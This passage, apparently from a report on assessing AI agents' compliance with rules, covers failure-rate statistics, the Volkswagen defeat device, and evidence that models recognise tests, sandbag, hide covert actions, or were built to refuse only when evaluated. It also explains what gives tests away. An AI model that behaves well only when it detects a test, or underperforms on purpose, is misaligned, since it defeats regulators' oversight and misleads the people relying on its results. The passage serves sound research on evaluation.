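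The test also often fails systems that meet the limit. A system that commits one violation in 20,000 tasks, half the permitted rate, completes 30,000 tests without a violation only 22% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, its rate would have to be about 1 in 585,000. A regulator can avoid this by running more tests and allowing a few violations. One violation in about 47,000 tests supports the same bound as none in 30,000. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives a formula for planning such a test. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, the formula gives about 315,000 tests if the regulator wants at most a 5% chance of failing a system at half the permitted rate and at most a 5% chance of passing one at the limit.

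### What the calculation takes for granted

All of these numbers depend on the assumptions that the tests represent real use, that each test is independent of the others, that the system stays the same, and that the tester recognises every violation. All four are less likely to hold for agents.

As with filters, the result can depend on the mix of tests. Wiesbrock's example is a system that tells cats from dogs. It gets 95% of cats and 85% of dogs right, and the supplier has promised a German customer 90% overall. A tester who picks 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94%, while one who picks 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. With cats and dogs in the same proportions as in Germany, the system scores 90.7%, so the supplier kept its promise, although one of two competent testers would have failed the system. The testers could have corrected their results by reweighting them, but only if they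 knew the real proportions.

Nobody knows in what proportions a new agent will receive different kinds of request. Suppose fraudsters send 1% of the bank's real requests and the bank's tests include none of them. The agent could then violate the rules in 1 of every 100 real requests, by failing on every fraudulent one, and still pass any number of tests. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, write that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that nobody at the time could calculate its reliability in one environment from tests in another. The assumption that tests represent real use also fails if a system recognises tests and behaves differently in them.

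An average can also satisfy a rule while the system treats some people much worse than others. Wiesbrock imagines a train that must fail to detect a person on the track at most once in 100 million cases. It misses light-skinned people once in 10 billion cases and dark-skinned people twice in 100 million. If both groups appear equally often, the average just about meets the requirement. A regulator who wants the limit to hold for each group must require the full number of tests for each group.

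Independence fails more quietly. If a tester writes 300 scenarios and has a language model reword each of them a hundred times, the 30,000 clean results may be worth little more than 300. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model with two numbers: $x$, the probability that a test fails, and $\lambda$, the probability that a failure is followed by another. The probability of $n$ clean tests is then

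$$(1-x)\left(1-\frac{(1-\lambda)x}{1-x}\right)^{n-1}$$

If $\lambda$, the probability that one failure is followed by another, equals the overall failure rate $x$, the tests are independent and the probability that $n$ tests find no failure is $(1-x)^n$. But if $x$ is 1 in 10,000 and $\lambda$ is 0.9, failures come in runs of ten on average, and the probability that 30,000 tests find no failure is 74%, compared with 5% if the tests were independent. If $\lambda = 1$, a million clean tests provide no more evidence than one.

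*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes several reasons why failures cluster. The first failure may corrupt the program's internal state, or conditions may get steadily harder. An agent that wrongly concludes early in a session that a customer has authorised it to move money may act on that mistake many times. Failures can also spread between agents. OpenAI has said that more than 1,000 of its agents were involved in the Hugging Face incident, and these should not count as 1,000 independent trials.

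Salako and Zhao also find, strangely, that clean tests can eventually reduce confidence in a system. This happens if the assessor starts with too little confidence in the system and suspects that failures may cluster. A decent system whose failures are rare and independent would probably fail at least once in a very long test, whereas a bad system whose failures all come together might well not fail at all. Once the test is long enough, the bad system is more likely than the decent one to produce a record with no failures.

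When a developer finds a violation and repairs the system, the earlier tests lose most of their value, because the repair may have introduced a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule this out except to run the repaired program for a long time without trouble. This matters for agents, which change often. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor at complex tasks and less likely to give up early, but worse at staying within its limits. A company that relied on its tests of the predecessor would have missed this decline.

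Finally, a clean result may mean that the tester missed a violation. If the tester catches a share $s$ of violations, $n$ clean tests support a rate below $3/(sn)$. A tester who catches 60% of violations and finds none in 30,000 tests can support a rate below 1 in 6,000, not 1 in 10,000. Unfair treatment of a customer is harder to detect than an unconfirmed payment, which is easy to find in the payment records. Evaluators also disagree about what counts as a violation in agent tests. A tester who relied on the agent's own report would be especially likely to miss violations by a model that misreports what it did.

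### Adding what the assessor already knows

The same problem is more severe for self-driving cars, and road safety researchers have worked out a way to combine testing with other evidence. In 2013, there were about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles driven by people on American roads. By the calculation above, a self-driving car would need to drive $3/(1.09 \times 10^{-8})$, or about 275 million, miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate was no higher. A study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had reached this figure by assuming that the assessor knew nothing about the car before testing it.

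In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) examine how prior knowledge changes what an assessor can conclude. If the car has a simple backup system that can bring it to a safe stop, and engineers have verified that system by ordinary methods, the assessor might be 90% confident before any road test that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver.

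Bayesian statistics can combine such a belief with test results, but this normally requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible fatality rate. The assessor has only one number, 90%, and no basis for spreading the remaining 10% over all the other rates. Choosing a convenient distribution would add unjustified assumptions, which could determine the answer when the data contain few or no failures.

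Zhao and colleagues avoid this with conservative Bayesian inference. They consider every prior distribution that fits the assessor's beliefs and choose the one that gives the least confidence after testing. Here that prior puts the whole 90% exactly on the engineering goal $\epsilon$, a hundredth of the human rate, and the other 10% just above $p$, the rate that the car has to beat. The 10% goes there because a bad car is hardest to tell from a good one when its rate is just over the limit.

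If $\theta$ is the assessor's confidence before testing, reaching 95% confidence means reaching odds of 19 to 1 that the car is good:

$$\frac{\theta}{1-\theta} \times \frac{(1-\epsilon)^n}{(1-p)^n} = 19 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \approx \frac{\ln\left(19\,(1-\theta)/\theta\right)}{p-\epsilon}$$

If the assessor's $\theta$ is 90%, the car must drive 69 million miles without a fatality. At 10% it must drive 476 million, far more than the classical method requires. At 50% the distance is about 273 million, which is close to the classical figure.

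Zhao and colleagues chose the 90% and 10% as illustrations rather than measuring them. But their method shows how structural evidence can enter a compliance assessment. A regulator who has examined how a system works and found good reason to trust it starts with more confidence and needs fewer tests.

Suppose the bank's regulator has inspected the payment system and seen that it rejects transfers the customer hasn't confirmed. The regulator is now 90% confident that unconfirmed payments happen at most once in 10 million requests. Under the formula, the regulator needs about 75,000 clean tests, instead of 300,000, to support the bank's claim of 1 in 100,000. If the regulator had found the check badly written and been 10% confident, about 520,000 would be needed.

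The starting confidence affects the result so much that it needs at least as much scrutiny as the tests. At 95%, the formula requires no tests, so a company has an obvious reason to argue for a high figure. The regulator should base the figure on evidence that it can check and that is relevant to the rule in question. The inspected payment check, for example, is good evidence about unconfirmed payments but not about whether the agent treats customers fairly.

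Regaining strong confidence after a failure also takes many tests. If one unconfirmed payment turned up in the bank's tests, the same method would require at least 540,000 tests in total, because a single failure is a hundred times more likely from a system at the limit than from one that meets the engineering goal. However many tests the bank runs, they can't support a rate below 1 in 10 million, the figure in the regulator's original belief, because the regulator didn't say how likely lower rates were.

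For many rules nobody will be able to defend a figure for $\theta$. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) offer a less numerical method in a set of templates they wrote for the British defence laboratory Dstl. They set out a safety argument as a claim, supported partly by trials and partly by evidence about development, and attach every specific doubt they can find, such as that the tests covered too little. The developer then has to answer each doubt. They say that calculating the combined confidence is still very much a research topic, and they expect the judgement to be qualitative in many cases. This approach seems right for most compliance claims, though it gives a regulator less protection against an assessor who is too optimistic.

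### Failure rates too low to test

Design evidence reduced the driving requirement by a factor of four, which doesn't help much when the requirement is thousands of times too large to meet. Aircraft software engineers faced this problem decades ago. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, consider a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. They calculate that a tester would wait an average of 1,141,550 years to see one failure when running one copy, or 114 years when running 10,000 copies at once.

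Finding and fixing faults is also a slow way to reach high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system whose developers repaired it after each failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing tends to find the frequent faults first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each appeared only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

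Most compliance claims about AI agents are much less demanding than this. If each simulated request took a minute, the bank could run 300,000 of them on a thousand copies of its agent in five hours. The hard part is making the simulated customers realistic and judging the results, and extra computers don't solve either problem.

Ruling out rare catastrophes by testing alone takes too many tests, so a common response is to combine several imperfect safeguards. If a model breaks a rule once in 1,000 tasks and a monitor misses one violation in 1,000, the combined rate is one in a million only if the two fail independently. Butler and Finelli examined the same idea in aviation, where separate teams write versions of the same program and the system uses the majority output. If three versions each fail once in a million runs and fail independently, wrong outputs will outvote the correct one only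 about three times in a trillion runs. But the teams may make the same mistakes. To show that two versions hardly ever fail together, a tester has to measure how often they do, which takes as many tests as the tester was trying to avoid.

The model and its monitor may also fail together, because a disguised request that causes one to fail may well cause the other to fail. In the worst case, this would happen once in 1,000 tasks. The supplier can test the monitor on planted violations. If it catches all of about 3,000, the result would support a miss rate below 1 in 1,000, provided the planted violations are as hard to notice as the model's own.

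Aviation has mostly dealt with the problem by relying on evidence about design. Regulators want catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to happen less than once in a billion hours, but Littlewood and Strigini note that this figure excludes software faults. For software, developers follow the DO-178C standard, which requires them to trace each requirement to the code that carries it out, review the work, and show that their tests exercised the code's structure. The requirements are stricter where a failure would be worse. The standard gives no guidance on predicting reliability from measurements taken during development. According to a passage quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, this is because available methods didn't give results anyone could be confident in.

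This is an uncomfortable precedent, because good development practice doesn't establish a failure rate either. *Design for Validation* reports that the British Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320 although the authority's head of avionics, Brian Perry, admitted that it couldn't fully verify the software. The paper recommends designing systems so that their reliability depends only on what engineers can measure accurately. The bank's payment check follows this principle.

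Aviation's methods don't carry over easily to the model itself, because an engineer can trace a requirement to particular lines of code but not to particular weights in a neural network. Researchers have proposed substitutes for the structural tests, such as checking that the test inputs activate every neuron. Wiesbrock objects that these substitutes can reveal systematic errors but don't establish that the system works well enough in its intended setting. Littlewood and Strigini thought that combining testing with other evidence would make it possible to demonstrate higher reliability, but not enough to meet the most extreme requirements. Later work on road testing doesn't overturn this conclusion.

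A tester who can see the model's output probabilities can learn more from each test than whether it passed. Suppose a model has a 1 in 50,000 chance, on average, of writing a particular forbidden command in response to 1,000 test prompts. If the tester runs each prompt once, all 1,000 will pass about 98% of the time, but the tester can still calculate the 1 in 50,000 average from the probabilities. The tester can also use the prompts with the highest probabilities to estimate the highest probability among a million prompts, assuming the unseen prompts follow the same pattern. The method is harder to use on an agent that reasons before it acts, because the probability of the command then depends on every line of reasoning the agent might have taken.

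### Do auditors need to know why a system fails?

The statistical argument does not settle whether a regulator should want to look inside a system with good test results. Casper and colleagues argue that testers who can only query a system face problems besides the limited number of queries. The choice of queries shapes the results, and a developer who knows the tests can train the system to pass them without correcting the underlying fault. A system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination even if its reasoning is biased. Language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match how they made them. If an auditor finds a fault, examples of bad outputs do little to help repair it.

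Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms for companies and regulators, rejects the case against black-box auditing in her blog post *Black box auditing is fine* (mathbabe, 2024). She gets all the historical data she can and looks at how the system treated actual people, rather than making up queries. If the audit shows that the system treated Black patients badly, she considers it a success and leaves it to someone else to find the cause. If a system consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests, she doesn't care what its reasoning looks like. She thinks explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense, and that auditors who were also paid to fix problems would have a conflict of interest.

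O'Neil is right about claims that concern outcomes across many real cases. Suppose a lender approves 60% of applicants from one group and 55% of equally qualified applicants from another. About 1,500 cases from each group would normally be enough to detect the gap, and a large lender has far more. Because the cases come from real use, the auditor doesn't have to guess what applicants are like. A theory of the lender's algorithm would add little, and a plausible one might distract the auditor from the gap.

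O'Neil is also right that a decision about compliance doesn't have to wait for an explanation. OpenAI decided against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra before it knew why the model had got worse, and Digital Trends reports that the company still plans to investigate the cause. The tests were enough to stop the release but not to repair the model. This supports Casper and colleagues on repair, but O'Neil never claimed that an audit should make repair possible.

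The two sides disagree less than it seems, because O'Neil has more access than a black-box auditor does. Companies give her records of what their systems decided about real people, sometimes because a regulator insists. Casper and colleagues would count much of that as outside-the-box access. An auditor who could only send queries to the lender's system would have to invent applicants, and the tests could again be unrepresentative.

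Her method doesn't work for a system that has no history. GPT-6.1 Astra had no public users whose treatment an auditor could study, so OpenAI had to construct its tests. Historical data are also weak evidence about rare and severe violations, since a million past cases with no violation support only the claim that the rate is below about 1 in 330,000. Such data can't support an absence claim, because a secret phrase that makes the agent skip the confirmation step leaves no trace in the records until somebody uses it. And where a rule depends on why a system acted, as with the car that speeds to avoid a crash, consistent outcomes don't show whether the system complied.

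### When testing is enough

Testing alone can establish compliance if the rule tolerates some violations and the tolerated rate is high enough to test. Suppose the bank's agent has to state the interest rate in every loan offer, and the regulator accepts one omission in 1,000. The bank randomly selects 3,000 of last month's real requests, each from a different customer, and runs them through the version of the agent it intends to use. Software checks each offer for the correct rate. If all 3,000 pass, the regulator has good evidence of compliance and doesn't need to look inside the model. When the bank changes the agent, it can repeat the test in an afternoon, using requests recent enough to resemble next month's.

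The test for unconfirmed payments needs 300,000 tasks, and simulated ones may not be realistic enough. The bank could instead introduce the agent gradually. If the bank gets a million requests a day and lets the agent handle a random 1%, it will have 300,000 real cases in a month. An agent ten times worse than claimed would probably make its first unconfirmed payment within three days, and about 30 over the month if nobody stopped it. The bank can detect those payments in its records and refund them.

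A gradual release is a test that can harm real people if the system fails. That risk is acceptable for payments because the bank can refund customers, provided it watches the agent closely and can switch it off. But the first violation of a rule against helping somebody build a biological weapon could cause the disaster that the rule was meant to prevent, so a regulator can't wait for evidence from real use.

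## Systems that behave differently when tested

A regulator who has to judge a system before release needs it to behave the same way in tests as it will in use. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software recognised the tests and made the cars run differently during them.

### Volkswagen's software and the road test

To be certified for US emissions, a car is tested in a laboratory, where it runs on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software checked the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the barometric pressure. The steering wheel's position can indicate a test because a car on rollers can run for miles without anyone turning the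 wheel. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* says that full emission controls came on only during tests. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, at up to 40 times the legal limit.

Yacobucci (2015), in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, explains that manufacturers had to retest cars after selling them, and that EPA tested a few dozen more each year in its own laboratory. Neither programme revealed Volkswagen's software. The European system, which relied more on government testing before sale, also missed it.

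Thompson, Carder and colleagues at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by fitting portable instruments to three diesel cars and driving them over five routes in California (*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, 2014). One car emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, although both were under the limit on the official laboratory cycle. That cycle includes a cold start, which usually raises emissions, while the road tests began with a warm engine, so the road figures should if anything have been lower. The third car, a BMW according to Yacobucci, met the limit except on a hilly rural route.

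The second car also drove nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State, and its emissions averaged six times the limit, or about 16 times what it had emitted in the laboratory. But on flat stretches, with cruise control set to 120 km/h, its emissions were under the limit, so a tester who had chosen only a flat motorway could have cleared it.

The road measurements also didn't show why the cars emitted so much. Volkswagen at first told regulators that a software problem was responsible and a voluntary recall would fix it. EPA issued its violation notice in September 2015, 16 months after the university's report and after Volkswagen had admitted what the software was for.

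Regulators responded by changing the tests and requiring manufacturers to disclose more. A week after the notice, EPA (2015) told manufacturers that it might test any vehicle under conditions reasonably expected in normal use, in addition to the standard cycles. In Europe, where a working group had been developing a road test since 2011, the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/646* (2016) set binding limits for emissions on the road. These were initially 2.1 times the standard limit of 80 mg of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, and later 1.5 times. Manufacturers also had to describe every special mode in which a car changes its emission controls, the conditions that trigger it, and which modes were likely to be active during the official tests.

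At first, only the approval authority could see these descriptions. The European Commission's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1832* (2018) deleted the confidentiality clause and let national authorities decide who gets access. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/443* (2023) requires some newer cars to have an indicator that shows, through the diagnostic port, when a special mode is running. Manufacturers must also prepare a document that lets an independent tester work out whether high emissions come from a declared mode or possibly from a defeat device, the legal term for a mechanism that disables emission controls.

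AI regulators can copy the road test more easily than the disclosure. Somebody at Volkswagen knew about the software and could have described it. During training, an AI model can learn to behave differently in test-like situations without anybody at the developer intending it, so the developer may not know there is anything to disclose.

### Two systems with the same test results

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents a theorem about how much a test can establish about a system that may react to signs of testing. In a test $E$, the tester can observe a finite subset $\mathcal{H}_E$ of the set $\mathcal{H}$ of all possible interactions. A hypothesis $\theta$ is a complete account of how the system behaves, including in situations that nobody tests. It specifies a policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid h, z)$, the probability that the system takes action $a$ after the interaction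 $h$ when it has seen the cue $z$. A cue is anything that correlates with being tested.

The theorem has three conditions:

1. The tester observes behaviour only on $\mathcal{H}_E$.
2. The system's policy can depend on $z$.
3. There are two different hypotheses, $\theta$ and $\theta'$, whose policies are identical on $\mathcal{H}_E$ and differ somewhere outside it.

Then $P_\theta(D) = P_{\theta'}(D)$ for every set of results $D$ that the test could produce, so no analysis of the results can distinguish $\theta$ from $\theta'$.

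The proof is short. The probability of observing an interaction $h_t$ of $t$ steps is

$$P_\theta(h_t) = \sum_{z} q(z)\, T(h_t) \prod_{i=1}^{t} \pi_\theta(a_i \mid h_{i-1}, o_i, z)$$

Here $q(z)$ is the probability that the test shows the system the cue $z$, and $T(h_t)$ is the probability that the tester gives the inputs in $h_t$, given the system's responses. At step $i$, the tester's input is $o_i$ and the system's response is $a_i$. The terms for the cue and the tester's inputs are the same for both hypotheses, and the third condition makes the policies the same too, so the likelihood ratio between the two systems is 1, however many tests the tester runs.

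The result depends almost entirely on the third condition, and would hold even for a system that had never detected a test. Any finite test leaves some inputs untried. Testers can normally manage this by drawing test cases at random from real use, because the untested cases will then mostly resemble the tested ones. This method fails when a system reacts to a cue that is present in every test but may be missing in real use, and running more tests with the same cue doesn't help.

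Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated agent that has to cross a grid without falling into lava. In the tests, the grid's bridge is always surrounded by visible guardrails. One agent avoids lava whether or not it sees guardrails, while another takes a risky shortcut when they are missing. Over 100,000 test runs each, the first failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. When guardrails were present only half the time, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

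He also built a language model with this property by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on about 1,500 examples. He trained it to answer a request with a label meaning "refuse" when told in its instructions that it was being evaluated, and to answer the same request with a label meaning "comply" when told that it was in real deployment. On new requests, the model gave the intended label every time in both settings.

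When Santos-Grueiro reworded the instructions but kept their meaning, the model gave the intended label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases. About two-thirds of the time it gave no valid label. The valid labels were "refuse" in 959 cases out of 960, whether the instructions described a test or real use. The model had apparently learned a particular wording rather than the idea of a test. Santos-Grueiro treats this result as further evidence of how little tests establish, but it also suggests that testers could detect such a model by rewording the instructions, though a more capable model might be harder to catch.

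One objection to the theorem is that training favours simple policies, and a policy with a hidden switch is more complicated than one without. Santos-Grueiro replies that his model learned the switch from a small dataset with ordinary methods. This only partly answers the objection, because he rewarded the switch directly. He showed that a developer can easily make such a model deliberately, but he did not show how often training produces one by accident.

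Santos-Grueiro says that tests remain indispensable for assessing capabilities and filtering out clearly incompetent systems. He claims only that good behaviour in a test can't rule out worse behaviour elsewhere, not that a system which passes is deceptive. How much a regulator should worry depends on how likely a system is to be hiding worse behaviour, and how reliably such a system would recognise the tests.

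### A hundred clean tests

Suppose the bank's regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that the bank's agent is a concealing system. Assume that such a system recognises a test 90% of the time and then behaves perfectly, that it makes an unconfirmed payment in 20% of the tests it doesn't recognise, and that an honest agent never makes one. The regulator runs 100 tests and finds no violations.

If the concealing system has a separate 90% chance of recognising each test, each test has a $0.1 \times 0.2 = 2\%$ chance of exposing it. It gets through all 100 with probability $0.98^{100}$, or about 13%, and the probability that the agent is concealing falls to

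$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.98^{100}}{0.1 \times 0.98^{100} + 0.9} \approx 1.5\%$$

But the tests may share a giveaway, such as a mock payment tool with an odd name. The system then either recognises all 100 tests or none of them, and the probability falls only to

$$\frac{0.1 \times (0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.8^{100})}{0.1 \times (0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.8^{100}) + 0.9} \approx 9.1\%$$

A million tests with the same giveaway would leave the probability at 9.1%. At that probability, the regulator should expect about 1.8% of real requests to end in an unconfirmed payment, assuming the system never mistakes real use for a test. If the regulator had ignored concealment, 30,000 clean tests would have seemed to support a rate of unconfirmed payments below 1 in 10,000.

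The regulator can do better with the same 100 tests by varying them or by making them harder to recognise. In the table, each design is a group of tests that share a giveaway, so the system recognises either every test in the group or none.

| The 100 tests | Chance of recognising a design | Chance that a concealing system passes | Probability of concealment after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| One design | 90% | 90% | 9.1% |
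| One more realistic design | 50% | 50% | 5.3% |
| Ten designs, ten tests each | 90% | 39% | 4.2% |
| Ten more realistic designs, ten tests each | 50% | 0.3% | 0.03% |

Doing both is far more effective than doing either alone, because the system then has to recognise ten unrelated designs, with a 50% chance of spotting each one. Ten designs that all use the same mock payment tool aren't unrelated and count as one, much as rewordings of one scenario count as one test.

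None of these percentages was measured on a real system, and the starting 10% is a guess. The all-or-none case probably fits most test suites better, since testers tend to reuse the same templates and tools. Its likelihood ratio of 0.9 doesn't depend on the starting guess, so a regulator who began at 50% would still be at 47% after the clean tests.

### Noticing a test and acting on it

AI models can sometimes detect when they are being tested. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), by Apollo Research, which tests leading models for deception, lists four recent models that speculated in their reasoning about being in a test, according to their developers' system cards. They are Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark. Such remarks can be rare, with a reported rate of 0.8% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, although Anthropic found more awareness of being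 tested in the model's activations than in its words.

A model may remark that it could be in a test without behaving differently because of that suspicion. For example, it may note that a customer's name looks invented and then ask for confirmation, as it would have done anyway. Comparing runs with and without such remarks isn't enough to show whether the suspicion changed the model's behaviour.

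Suppose a tester runs 1,000 crude scenarios and 1,000 subtle ones. The model remarks on being tested in 60% of the crude scenarios and 10% of the subtle ones. It breaks the rule in 5% of the crude scenarios and 20% of the subtle ones, whether or not it has made the remark. The 700 runs with a remark will then contain about 50 violations (7%), and the 1,300 runs without one about 200 (15%). Noticing the test has no effect in this example, but it appears to halve the violation rate because the subtle scenarios are both more tempting and harder to recognise as tests.

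To find out whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour, researchers have to change that awareness while keeping the scenario the same. Apollo Research and OpenAI did this in 2025 with o3, an OpenAI model that reasons in text before it acts. They edited its reasoning and measured how often it then took covert actions (roughly, misbehaviour that it hid).

| Edit to o3's reasoning | Covert actions before | Covert actions after |
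|---|---|---|
| Remove remarks about being tested | 13.2% | 24.2% |
| Insert remarks about being tested | 24.5% | 18.6% |

Both edits moved the rate in the direction expected if the system were concealing its behaviour. The starting rates differ, presumably because the researchers could remove such remarks only from runs that contained them. In both comparisons the rate without the remarks was about 24%, which makes the result more convincing. Inserting remarks had a smaller effect than removing them, perhaps because an inserted remark fits the rest of the reasoning less well.

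Awareness of testing made the tests a poor measure of how often o3 misbehaved. If real use resembles the runs without awareness, a tester who saw only runs with it would have estimated o3's rate of covert action at little more than half its true value. The tests could still show that o3 misbehaved, however. Unlike Volkswagen's cars, which complied when tested, o3 acted covertly in 13.2% of the runs with remarks about testing, and at that rate 20 tests have a 94% chance of catching at least one covert action.

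The experiment covers one model, now old, in scenarios built to tempt it. Editing a model's reasoning may also change its behaviour in ways unrelated to testing. The result is still better evidence than the remarks in system cards, however many there are, because only the experiment separates the effect of awareness of being tested from everything else that varies between runs.

Apollo Research concludes that evaluators should assume that awareness of being tested is always present and materially affects every evaluation by testers who can only query the model. This is a reasonable precaution, but it goes further than the evidence, and Apollo Research would benefit from the deeper access it recommends. How much awareness matters also depends on the rule. A model has little to gain by including the interest rate in a loan offer during tests and omitting it otherwise, although a quirk of training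 could produce the same behaviour. Santos-Grueiro's theorem covers both strategic behaviour and fragility, since the test results look the same.

A test can also overstate how often an agent would attack in real use, because an agent that takes its surroundings for a simulation may try an attack that it would avoid if it thought the targets were real. AISI's warning that signs of a simulation may have affected GPT-6 Astra's behaviour can be read this way. This possibility is only partly reassuring, because an agent that mistakes a real company for part of an exercise could do real damage.

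### Low scores on purpose

A system that hides its capabilities would deliberately do badly on capability tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research says that it and others have seen models do this, and it names several models from 2024, including OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, among those capable of this kind of deception. The EU AI Act's code of practice for general-purpose models asks providers to choose testing methods that minimise the risk of sandbagging.

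Underperforming on a test matters wherever a rule applies only to systems that can do something dangerous. If a company must add safeguards once its model scores 70% on a test of hacking skill, a model that could score 90% but scores 60% would not trigger that requirement. The same problem affects the bank's claim that its agent can't get round the transfer limit even when it tries, because a test can't support that claim if the agent doesn't try.

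High scores are much harder to fake than low ones. Solving a hard problem shows that a model has the ability, provided it hadn't seen the answer beforehand, but a model that fails may lack the ability or be hiding it, or the tester may not have tried hard enough to bring it out. The company may also prefer a low score, so a regulator should ask what instructions, tools and time the model had, as well as what it scored.

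Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test, is detectable when it pushes a model's score well below chance. On 100 four-option questions, a model that guesses at random will get about 25 right. The chance that it gets five or fewer is about 1 in 9 million, so a score of 5 would mean that the model knew many of the answers and avoided them. But if a model could get 90 right and deliberately got 60, its score would not reveal this, because many models score 60 without sandbagging.

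A tester can also change the model's incentive to score well. Suppose the model scores 90 under neutral instructions and 60 after reading that high scores will lead to restrictions. The tester then knows that the model has the ability and will hide it. If the two scores are the same, the model may be honest, or it may have worked out the stakes without the hint and underperformed both times. A tester who can only query the model has no general way to tell these two cases apart, so a low score is evidence that the system lacks an ability only to the extent that the tester can rule out sandbagging.

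### Making tests harder to recognise

Realistic tests give the system less to go on. Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how much they can help:

$$V \le \sqrt{2\, I(Z; R)}$$

Here $R$ is whether the system is in a test or in real use, each equally likely, and $Z$ is everything the system can observe. The mutual information $I(Z;R)$ measures how much information $Z$ provides about $R$. $V$ is the largest possible difference between a behaviour's probability in tests and its probability in real use. If nothing in $Z$ distinguishes the two settings, $I(Z;R)$ is zero and the system must behave the same way in both.

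With a single cue that is right 60% of the time, $I(Z;R)$ is about 0.02 and the violation rate can differ between tests and use by up to 20 percentage points. With a cue that is right 51% of the time, the gap can still be 2 points, which is 2,000 times the bank's claimed rate of 1 in 100,000. Realistic tests can therefore rule out a large difference between tests and use, but realism alone can't establish that violations are very rare.

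The formula also provides a way to measure realism. A tester could mix equal numbers of test records and real ones and have a strong model sort them. If the model sorts 90% correctly, the tests aren't realistic, however natural they look to the people who wrote them. If the model can't sort them, that is weaker evidence that the tests are realistic, because the system being tested may notice something the sorting model missed.

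Long tasks are especially hard to fake. If each step of a simulated task has a 2% chance of containing a giveaway, independently of the others, a 50-step task contains at least one about 64% of the time. An agent with internet access can check whether the company it supposedly works for exists. Some situations, such as an attempt to build a biological weapon, are unsafe to stage realistically. Even a realistic setting may not reveal a problem, as in the Volkswagen case, where the second car passed on the flat motorway.

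Unannounced tests address a different problem, that the company may recognise the tester. A supplier could easily give the regulator's account a stricter configuration than its customers get. To prevent this, the regulator could open ordinary accounts at the bank in the names of several inspectors, deposit real money and make requests as any customer would. The agent would use the real payment system, so it would have no mock tool to notice. If it made an unconfirmed payment, the regulator would lose a little of its own money.

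However, the requests can still reveal the test. An elaborate attempt to trick the agent looks like a test whoever sends it, and the bank's misuse monitoring might block the inspectors' accounts before they finish. Inspectors would also struggle to make 300,000 requests by hand. Unannounced tests are better suited to checking whether the company's reported results hold outside its own test environment. If the company's tests found violations in 1 request in 1,000 and the inspectors find 10 in 500, something is wrong with the company's tests.

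The bank can avoid invented requests by replaying last month's real ones through the new version of its agent before release. This works well for single answers, such as loan offers. But an agent that acts in several steps soon takes steps that the record doesn't cover. If last month's agent looked up the customer's balance and the new one asks for a list of payees, the record doesn't contain that list, so the tester has to simulate it and may introduce a sign that this is a test. The customer's next message was also a response to the old agent, so it may make no sense after what the new one has done.

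Replayed requests can also contain cues that the model is being tested, such as month-old dates or earlier turns written in a different model's style. The method also can't cover requests that customers make only because the new version can do more. OpenAI used a version of this method when it simulated Astra taking over old coding tasks from the company's staff. Astra misused a token in that simulation, which suggests that such tasks can produce violations nobody would have thought to script.

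Monitoring in use has the advantage that the situation is real. A system that behaves well only when it recognises a test will eventually misbehave in service, and the bank can compare its violation rate there with its rate in tests. If the tests found no unconfirmed payments in 100,000 requests and the first 10,000 real requests produce five, the tests were misleading, whatever the reason. The university's researchers made the same comparison with the cars.

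The regulator can also place tests among the real requests. If one live request in 1,000 comes from an inspector and the agent can't tell which, it can't behave well only for inspectors. But as with unannounced tests, this works only if the inspectors' requests look like everyone else's.

Like a gradual release, monitoring finds a violation only after the harm has begun, and only if the violation leaves a record somebody recognises. The new European cars have an indicator that shows which mode is running, but nobody can yet build one for an AI model whose modes are unknown. Monitoring also covers only what has happened so far. An agent that skips confirmation only for transfers above £1 million could work for a year at a bank with few rich customers without a violation appearing in the log.

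## Evidence from inside the model

An examiner who can look inside the bank's agent can investigate how it would handle a £2 million transfer before any customer requests one. The examiner can compare what the model computes for large and small transfers, alter those computations to see whether the agent still asks for confirmation, or retrain a copy to find out what it can do.

| Technique | What goes in | What comes out | What it can support |
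|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations from labelled examples | A score for each new response | The model represents some property, such as being in a test |
| Activation patching | Two inputs and a place in the model | The change in behaviour when activations from one input replace those from the other | That place affects the behaviour |
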